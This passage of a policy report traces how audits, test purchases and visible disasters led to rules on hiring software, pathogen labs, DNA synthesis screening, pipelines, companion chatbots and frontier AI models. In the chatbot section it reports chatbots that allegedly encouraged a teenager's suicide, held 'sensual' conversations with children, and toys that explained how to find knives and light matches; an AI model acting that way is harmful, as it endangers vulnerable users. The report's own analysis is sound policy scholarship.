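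The city could look for violations itself, but it has mostly waited for complaints. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. The department had also examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The auditors also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and three quarters of their calls about hiring software never reached the right department.

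The city relied on complaints to enforce a law against a statistical harm. Even a working telephone line for those complaints would not have helped much, because rejected applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

The law scores 4. The city had not announced any fines under it when the comptroller published his review. No particular audit seems to have prompted the law. The council took up the bill in early 2020, when biased hiring software was already a familiar subject. Reuters had reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting program that marked down women's applications.

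### The unreported infection at Texas A&M

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease that can cause months of fever, after cleaning a chamber in which the laboratory exposed animals to the bacteria. Federal rules required the university to report the infection to the CDC at once, but it did not.

Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, uncovered the case by requesting the university's biosafety records under Texas law. The university reported the infection in April 2007, a year after doctors had diagnosed it. Hammond then obtained records indicating that three other workers had been in contact with the bacteria that cause Q fever. In June the CDC suspended the university's work on the most dangerous pathogens. Its inspectors found further violations that summer, and the university paid the $1 million penalty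 in February 2008.

The CDC had the right to inspect the laboratory at Texas A&M but relied on the university to report its own accidents. Hammond had no right to enter the building, but he could demand documents because the university is public. A private company could have refused his request.

The penalty scores 5, and it is unlikely to have come without Hammond, since the university had already kept quiet for a year. However, the penalty enforced an existing rule. The search for a new rule, which scores 1, began that October, when a House committee held a hearing on the growing number of high-containment laboratories, which are built to handle dangerous pathogens.

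### The call for a single laboratory overseer

At that hearing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) testified that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the United States had. An agency cannot audit a laboratory it does not know about. In 2009 the GAO recommended that a single federal body oversee them all.

GAO has repeated the recommendation ever since and restated it in 2023, but the government had still not acted on it by December 2025. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) explains that the body it recommends would judge the combined risk from all these laboratories, including the risk from privately funded research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

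The office's auditors have had more success with smaller requests. Over a decade, they made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research, and federal departments carried out all but nine. The true number carried out may be slightly lower, since the same office once marked the Cyber Safety Review Board's SolarWinds review as "fully implemented" when it hadn't been written. It makes sense that smaller requests succeed more often, because a department can improve its own training or inspections but can't give itself authority over other departments and private companies.

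Members of both houses introduced bills in March 2025 to create an independent board that would approve federal funding for risky biological research, but neither has become law. The federal policy of July 2026 set up a single review body for such proposals. The policy also replaced rules built around a list of pathogens with a test based on what the research could lead to (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). This comes closer to what the auditors wanted than anything before it. But the new body judges proposals and doesn't inspect laboratories, and it doesn't cover private research. There is also little sign that the office's recommendation shaped the policy. The recommendation for a single overseer therefore scores 1 after 17 years.

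### Ordering smallpox DNA by post

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and by checking who the customer is. The public can't see whether a company does either, but a journalist can ask the company or place a test order.

For *Your bioweapon is in the mail* (2005), New Scientist asked 16 DNA suppliers whether they screened orders. Of the 12 that replied, five screened every order and four screened only some. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome, 78 letters out of about 185,000, and had it sent to a house in London. Morton (2006), in *Newspaper investigation highlights bioterror fears*, reported that the supplier had not screened the sequence. Morton added that such an order was routine to biologists but could shock everyone else,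 including legislators.

That summer, seven suppliers formed a consortium to agree on safety practices. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, think it likely that the industry took the Guardian story as a warning about its reputation. But the idea of screening orders was older than the story. Blue Heron, one of the seven, had been screening since soon after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church had proposed screening every order, and suppliers had discussed it at a conference in May 2006. The suppliers also wanted to avoid more laws like one that Congress had passed in 2004, which made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus and defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the smallpox vaccine. The Guardian's purchase probably brought the consortium forward by some months,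 and scores 2.

The government was slower. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity already had a working group on the subject, and in December 2006 the board recommended mandatory screening standards and that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that followed them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, which was easy to update and required no new regulator.

Suppliers were still arguing about how thorough screening should be. In 2009 two of the largest proposed a fully automatic check that would have been cheaper than having experts review doubtful orders. Critics called it less effective, and the companies withdrew it within about two months. In October 2010 the government published its guidance, asking suppliers to screen all orders for double-stranded DNA, look for warning signs about customers and keep records for eight years. This too scores 2. The Guardian's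 order, by then more than four years old, had little to do with the guidance.

### From guidance to a condition on grants

Suppliers that ignored the guidance faced no penalty, though a 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, found that compliance was widespread. The report also proposed requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that complied. These researchers bought so much of the DNA sold in America that this grant condition would give the other suppliers a strong reason to follow the guidance. The advisory board had made the same proposal nine years earlier, but neither proposal led to action.

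States made little progress. A Maryland bill would have required suppliers to obtain a certificate, but its sponsors withdrew it in 2021 after a trade association argued that the matter needed federal regulation. California passed a milder law in 2022, which scores 3. It required the state university system to write purchasing rules favouring suppliers with safeguards.

President Biden's order on AI made screening of synthetic DNA a condition of federal funding in October 2023, because officials feared that AI would help people misuse it. The health department had been revising its screening guidance since 2020 and published the new version that same month, but the guidance was still voluntary. Concern about AI therefore seems to have turned an old recommendation into a requirement. This is a good example of Kingdon's policy window, because the proposal had been ready for 17 years.

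*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the requirement's starting date as 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. Officials announced on the health department's page about the old rules, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that they would post the new ones once they were available. The new rules took a year and a half to appear. Meanwhile, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers confused about which guidelines applied. The voluntary 2023 guidance still seemed to be in effect, but some researchers thought the 2024 rules had cancelled it.

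### The 1918 flu test

In May 2024, while the Biden administration was finishing its rules, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt published the results of a much larger test purchase. They had asked 38 suppliers for pieces of DNA related to the 1918 flu virus, and 36 were willing to provide them. Twelve of the companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's main safety group.

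The consortium called the test misleading. It said the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the DNA and the customer correctly. The point about customer checks is fair, since selling to a real laboratory is different from selling to a stranger. The reply is less reassuring about suppliers outside the consortium. The two sides could not settle the argument because the government had never made clear exactly which sequences a supplier should flag.

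The test came too late to have caused the funding condition, which Biden had ordered seven months earlier. It also didn't obviously make the rules stricter, since the final version that September covered fewer sequences than the April draft. The test scores 1 at most. A later test had a quicker practical effect. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two DNA suppliers reported gaps in several screening programs and helped write a patch, after which the software caught 97 percent of the dangerous orders.

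### The policy of November 2026

The White House published its replacement on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more letters, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must normally reject any job that an approved screening program has not authorised.

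The old rules for nucleic acid synthesis screening let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that under the new rules, NIST will set standards and check suppliers' screening programs against them, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. NIST will also run its own adversarial tests. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. On paper, the policy provides for access, a standard, publication and a duty to respond, though NIST's part depends on funding from Congress.

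Biden's 2023 order, in which he directed the Department of Homeland Security to develop adversarial tests, came before the 1918 flu test, so the idea did not originate with that test. The policy scores 3 and does not take full effect until October 2027.

### The bills to cover everyone else

The policy doesn't bind laboratories that take no federal money. They do an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The problem is larger abroad. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide publicly show that they screen.

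Unusually, much of the industry wants the law to require screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter from June whose signers included American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, because they compete with companies that don't bear the expense. Screening also becomes a larger share of their costs as DNA gets cheaper, because it takes expert time, which doesn't get cheaper. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, support mandatory screening but warn that large suppliers can absorb its costs more easily than small ones.

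Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would cover every supplier selling to American customers. It would also set up audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, as PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records. Both bills score 1 and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge them and try again early in the next Congress.

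Mehta and Hopkins argue that a policy window is open, and count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Their list includes letters from members of Congress, strategy papers and bills that never passed, so it is a better measure of attention than of reform. Their argument that an American law would affect suppliers abroad is more persuasive. American customers buy about 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so many foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep selling to them.

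Europe may act first. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would make all suppliers in the EU screen their orders. National authorities would audit the suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the law to be adopted in 2027, 21 years after the Guardian's reporter received his parcel. It would be the first general screening requirement to score 4.

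## How visible disasters compare

The proposal to screen synthetic DNA took 17 years to become even a condition on federal grants. Rules can also come slowly or address the wrong problem after a disaster that everyone saw. The anthrax letters, COVID-19, the Colonial Pipeline shutdown and the deaths of teenagers who used chatbots give some idea of how much difference visibility makes. The relevant questions for each are how long a rule took once the public knew of the harm, how binding it was, and whether it dealt with what had gone wrong.

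### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. One Senate office building stayed closed for three months. Federal legislators had therefore felt the danger themselves, as California legislators would in the following spring's payroll breach.

Two laws followed the anthrax letters, but the letters are a good explanation for only the second. The first, the Patriot Act, was signed three weeks after the first death and made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. However, the Justice Department had sent Congress a draft in response to the attacks of 11 September that already included a section tightening the law on biological weapons. It sent that draft on 19 September, before doctors diagnosed the first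 anthrax case in October.

The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 passes the timing test. A 1996 law required laboratories to register only if they shipped or received certain dangerous pathogens, so a laboratory that only stored anthrax in a freezer did not have to tell anyone. The 2002 act required everyone who possessed these pathogens to register and their staff to pass a federal background check. The act took eight months and scores 5 on the outcome scale because Texas A&M's penalty came under these rules.

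The act was a poorer match for the attacks that prompted it. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the background checks were aimed at the wrong people, because Ivins kept working with dangerous pathogens for years after they began. President Obama ordered closer vetting of such insiders only in 2010. The attacks had also brought a surge of biodefence funding, which helped pay for the new high-containment laboratories that worried Congress in 2007 and that gave more people the kind of access Ivins had.

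### COVID-19 and pathogen research

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and the public could see the harm without help from specialists. Its cause is still in dispute. Many scientists think the virus reached people through animals sold at a market in Wuhan, while others suspect a leak from a laboratory in the city. American intelligence agencies have disagreed, mostly with low confidence. Anyone writing rules on pathogen research must therefore do so without knowing whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic.

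The COVID-19 pandemic at first delayed new rules on risky pathogen research. In January 2020 the government's biosecurity advisory board began to review the 2017 framework for this research, but it then put the work aside for about two years. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China. The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. That policy drew on the board's review, so it might well have come without the pandemic.

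President Trump ordered a replacement for the Biden policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. A White House fact sheet mentioned his long-held theory that the virus had leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, but they took 14 months. The new policy, which scores 3, came in 2026, more than six years after the pandemic began.

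By contrast, the laboratory lapses of 2014 killed nobody, but everyone agreed on what had happened, and the lapses led to a funding pause within four months. The disagreement over COVID-19's origin also makes it hard to judge how well the 2026 policy fits the danger. If the virus came from a market, the policy addresses a different danger. If it came from a laboratory in Wuhan, a condition on American grants covers only the small part of such research that Americans fund.

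But the pandemic also led some states to permanently weaken officials' powers to protect public health. Kaiser Health News had counted at least 26 such states by September 2021.

### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

On 7 May 2021 Colonial Pipeline found ransomware on its business computers and shut down a pipeline that carried about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline as well as airport security, had until then only published voluntary guidelines for pipelines. On 27 May it ordered the operators of the most important pipelines to report cyber incidents within 12 hours, and a second directive in July required specific protections. The directives score 4. They were clearly a response to the shutdown, unlike Executive Order 14028, which Biden signed while the pipeline was shut down.

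TSA could act within 20 days because a law passed after 11 September 2001 already let it issue emergency security directives without asking for public comment.

TSA had the same power in February 2020, when the federal cybersecurity agency disclosed a ransomware attack on an unnamed natural gas facility. The operator had shut down a pipeline for about two days, but hardly anyone outside the industry noticed, and TSA's guidelines stayed voluntary. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of these rules offers, although the gas shutdown was smaller, and by May 2021 there was a new president and the SolarWinds hack had made officials more anxious.

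The pipeline directives addressed the right problem, but clumsily. Colonial's attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The July directive called for multi-factor authentication and for separating business computers from pipeline controls, so that a company could keep one running if it lost the other. Operators complained that the requirements were too rigid for industrial equipment, and a year later TSA rewrote them to let companies choose their own methods.

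Water utilities had similar weaknesses but had not suffered a shutdown on that scale. When the Environmental Protection Agency told states in 2023 to check the cybersecurity of water systems, three states and two utility associations challenged the requirement in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. The agency also had weaker legal authority than TSA, so the lack of a disaster was not the only difference.

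### Chatbot deaths and SB 243

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. The public learned of the chatbot's role that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. She claimed that the bot had encouraged him to "come home" seconds before he died, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. A death is visible, but the evidence of a chatbot's part in it is in private conversations. This harm became visible because Setzer's mother read them and went to court.

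Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) on 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit. She testified for the bill at several hearings. In April another teenager, Adam Raine of California, killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI in August. Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October, just under a year after Garcia sued.

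SB 243, which scores 4, requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. It also requires reminders that the user is talking to a machine, adds some protections for known minors, and lets injured people sue.

Raine's death cannot have prompted SB 243, but it may have helped the bill pass. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the bill met opposition at first and gained a lot of support after he died. News also emerged in August that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children (CalMatters, 2025).

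The bill was also getting weaker, which makes the final votes of 59–1 and 33–3 harder to interpret. A California Legislature analysis describes an earlier version that required independent audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use. Both provisions were later removed. After the changes, an industry group that had opposed the bill came to support it, while some child safety groups withdrew their support. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm.

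Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that New York put a similar duty to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts in its 2025 budget. That was months before the public heard of Raine, so California would probably have passed some law without his case. New York's law doesn't show whether California would have done so without Setzer's case, because that lawsuit was already national news when New York acted.

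The duty to refer users to a crisis service might not have helped Raine. OpenAI told a court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Under SB 243, a company could also direct a user to seek help and let the conversation continue.

### Adam's Law and the bills in Congress

California tried again within a year. Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Raine, on 10 September 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, submit to independent audits, and turn off the chatbot's lasting memory of past conversations by default. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

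Much of the law came from proposals that had failed in 2025. It brings back the audits. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, says the law's liability for harmful outputs, including emotional manipulation that isolates a child from friends and family, builds on AB 1064. OpenAI backed the law, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Raine's death best explains the change. In a statement from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the law's authors, had called the death "not an edge case" but a warning.

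This law also scores 4 and fits the harm better than SB 243, though perhaps less well than some parents expect. Lecher wrote that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong read the law as allowing an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line instead of alerting the parents.

Newsom signed 12 other child safety laws that week. One temporarily bans toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026) mentions plush toys that explained how to light matches and find knives. Researchers at the consumer group US PIRG had found such answers by testing toys in 2025, before any widely reported injury. Testing therefore did more to prompt the toy ban than a disaster did, though the ban would surely have been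 harder to pass if the chatbot deaths had not already alarmed legislators.

Congress has not passed a law on children's use of chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the House voted 267 to 117 in June for a bill that includes parental controls for chatbots. A Senate committee unanimously approved its own package in August. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) explains that senators want technology companies to have a legal duty to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, a duty the House bill leaves out. The federal effort scores 1 so far.

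### Is a visible disaster necessary?

| Event | Main rule | Time from public knowledge to rule | Score | Fit to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters | Bioterrorism Act, 2002 | 8 months | 5 | Partial: weak against insiders |
| COVID-19 | Pathogen research policy, 2026 | Over 6 years | 3 | Unknown, because the cause is disputed |
| Colonial Pipeline | TSA directives, 2021 | 20 days | 4 | Good after revision, but only for pipelines |
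| Chatbot deaths | SB 243, 2025 | Almost 12 months | 4 | Weak until Adam's Law |

Binding rules on private companies can pass without a visible disaster. No catastrophe had occurred when Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes duties on frontier developers, two weeks before he signed SB 243. Europe's cybersecurity rule for cars followed hacking demonstrations, and California's breach notification law followed a data theft that the victims could not have noticed themselves.

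Still, three of the four visible events led to such a rule within a year, while most of the hidden harms led only to hearings, pledges or rules for government. That comparison makes visible disasters look more likely to produce rules than they are, because these four are well known partly for what followed them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. A House subcommittee held a hearing, but no binding American rule followed, so the outage scores 1.

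The two ransomware attacks on pipelines are better evidence that visibility matters, because the regulator and its powers were the same both times. COVID-19 suggests that people have to see the cause as well as the damage.

### Waiting for a wake-up call

Some people who want stricter AI rules expect a disaster to make those rules politically possible. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the policy writer Anton Leicht thinks this is a poor plan. He compares it to France's response to German rearmament in the 1930s. The French were alarmed and strengthened the Maginot Line, fortifications suited to the previous war, and in 1940 the German army went around it.

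Leicht gives several reasons to expect the same with AI. Safeguards may stop small-time criminals but not a determined group, so the first harm anyone notices could be enormous. Investigators may discover AI's role in a cyberattack or an epidemic only after attention has moved on, and by then governments will have tightened network security or pandemic defences and left AI models alone. The first shock might also concern a lesser problem, such as deepfakes. Politicians would take positions in response, and a later, more relevant shock would change fewer minds.

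The anthrax letters support his point about aim, and COVID-19 supports his point about timing. The chatbot deaths are evidence against his view that the first shock matters most, because California passed a weak law and then a much stronger one eleven months later. They fit better with his worry about lesser problems, since California took no visible action on OpenAI's request to tighten SB 53 while it was finishing 13 laws on children and technology, though the request came very late in the session.

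Holly Elmore (2025), founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, objects in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that people don't automatically understand what a disaster means. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, and most people have lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. In her view, an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. The Colonial shutdown met all three conditions, at least for the officials at TSA.

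One counterargument is that binding rules seldom pass without a shock, however much groundwork people do. Stefan Torges, commenting on Elmore's essay, pointed to political science research in which policy changes little for long periods and then shifts suddenly after a crisis. He thought ChatGPT had been such a shock for AI, although few of the resulting policies lasted. TSA's inaction after the 2020 attack on a gas facility supports this view.

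Both sides want proposals ready in advance, but they may differ on when to press them. Another commenter suggested holding some back until a policy window opens, to avoid losing credibility by pressing too early. Elmore saw no conflict with her own view, as long as part of the movement keeps up the slow persuasion. California's experience supports pressing early. AB 1064 failed in 2025, but the legislators who wrote it had already argued over the wording with industry and the governor, and parts of it were ready for Adam's Law the next year.

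## How a warning signal becomes a statute

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, grew out of a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed, much as Adam's Law did a year later. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. No disaster had prompted it, and the models it covered did not exist yet. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, about ten times as many operations as the most advanced models of the time had used.

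### The case for SB 1047

The evidence for California's SB 1047 consisted almost entirely of warnings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opens with the "Right to Warn" letter that AI company insiders had published earlier that month. It also quotes the statement on extinction and the 2023 letter asking for a pause, which prompted no government action when it came out but helped justify the bill a year later.

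Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it. Among researchers, Hinton and Bengio publicly supported the bill, while Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li among the bill's critics.

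Wiener weakened the bill over the summer. The June version would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and would have created a state division to supervise them. The final version required only "reasonable care" and dropped the division, though it kept a supervisory board. Anthropic had requested several of these changes, and its chief executive then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI remained opposed. The concessions did not increase support in the Senate, which had passed the bill 32–1 in May and approved the weaker version 30–9.

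### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that its requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of where AI's abilities were heading. In the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI, whereas SB 1047 addressed risks that nobody had yet seen.

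Wiener rejected the complaint about evidence and replied that the companies' voluntary commitments were unenforceable, according to a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047's size threshold can't have been decisive, because SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 instead changed what a developer above the threshold had to do. SB 1047 scores 1 on the outcome scale.

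### The governor's expert group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would advise the state. She led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They published a draft in March 2025 and, after taking comments, a final version on 17 June.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that when nobody has been hurt, policymakers can still use theory, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

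The experts also listed what had changed since the veto, and much of their evidence came from the developers. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks. The experts also cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. The companies' disclosures were harder to dismiss than an open letter because the companies had a commercial interest in their models looking safe.

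The report did not endorse any bill. It recommended transparency, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". SB 1047 had already contained versions of all four, but none of the report's eight principles called for the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models or its requirement that developers be able to shut models down. The experts therefore did more to identify the part of Wiener's old bill that Newsom could accept than to supply new ideas.

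### SB 53

In early 2025, SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Senator Scott Wiener added safety duties on 9 July, three weeks after the experts' final report. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, quotes the report's passage on growing evidence of danger and presents the new duties as a way to make AI companies' existing voluntary commitments binding. It also mentions the US Senate's 99–1 vote on 1 July to drop a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

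In early September, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits and, at about the same time, narrowed the whistleblower clause. Winshell reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The table compares the signed bill with the one he had vetoed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

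| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Standard of care | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | None beyond the company's own plan |
| Release of a model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its models | No requirement |
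| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| New supervisory body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered, ten times the maximum fine under SB 53. But it would have allowed that fine only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large company for breaking its published plan even when there is no harm or imminent threat.

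The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. On that reading, SB 53 kept the core of the bill. The most important requirement it dropped was probably the duty of reasonable care, because that duty would have let a court decide that a company's plan was inadequate. Under SB 53, a company that writes an undemanding plan on the required topics and follows it has largely obeyed the law.

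SB 53 scores 4. New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill five days before the final version of the expert report came out, so some state would probably have passed a law like SB 53 without the report.

### New York and Illinois

That New York bill, the RAISE Act, also lost its strictest parts before it became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill also lost an audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

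Illinois moved fastest. Its legislators announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, and the Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May. The House passed it unanimously, and it cleared the legislature on 29 May. Legislators could move quickly because they were copying from other states. Law firms that compared the three states' laws found nearly the same definitions and thresholds. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Dougherty (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for leaving AI regulation to the states.

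The Illinois law requires an annual audit by an independent firm, a provision that California and New York had dropped. Bommasani and colleagues had mentioned Illinois and New York bills with such audits in June 2025, so the proposal was at least a year old when Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion two weeks after the signing. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, five weeks before legislators announced SB 315, may have helped the bill advance, but it was not the source of the text. The New York and Illinois laws both score 4 and take effect on 1 January 2027.

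### What made the difference

California comes close to a before-and-after comparison, because Senator Wiener sent bills on the same subject to the same governor a year apart. Wiener chaired the Senate's budget committee, as Steve Peace had when he pushed through breach notification in 2002. A sponsor that powerful can get a bill to the governor's desk. But Wiener had as much power in 2024, when the governor vetoed his first bill, so his power doesn't explain why the second one became law.

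Disclosure rules did have a new messenger in Li's group. Li had criticised SB 1047, so the group's support for the rules was hard to portray as alarmist. Newsom had chosen the group himself, so vetoing a bill based on its advice would have been awkward. But a trusted messenger can't be essential, because New York and Illinois passed their laws without a panel of this kind.

Each of the three laws had terms that at least some leading developers would accept. Anthropic backed California's law, and Anthropic and OpenAI backed Illinois's. Having text ready to use also helped, and each law made the next one easier to write.

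None of the three states had an agency that could already regulate AI models, so Wiener needed a new statute, unlike the TSA after the Colonial shutdown. That gave his opponents several chances to stop him, and in the end they only had to persuade the governor to veto the bill.

### What stood in the way

The dispute over the evidence was Newsom's stated reason for the veto. The International AI Safety Report, which Bommasani and colleagues quote, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials risk adopting useless rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait for proof. The dispute arose partly from secrecy, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. The California experts could cite the companies' test results only because the companies had published them. The experts noted that tobacco companies had suppressed research on their products, but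 did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

The effect of lobbying is harder to measure. Google thanked Newsom after the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), but that doesn't prove lobbying changed his mind. The New York case is clearer, since the legislature had already passed the provisions that later negotiations removed.

Fear of falling behind also mattered. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. The expert group countered that a serious safety failure could damage the credibility of American AI abroad. The fear has had more influence in Washington, where the rival is China, and it helped delay Trump's executive order in May 2026.

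### Lessons from Chernobyl and the ozone hole

The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, looked at when alarming events lead to international agreements. It proposed five conditions:

- a capable institution already exists
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- governments' political interests are aligned
- a solution is available

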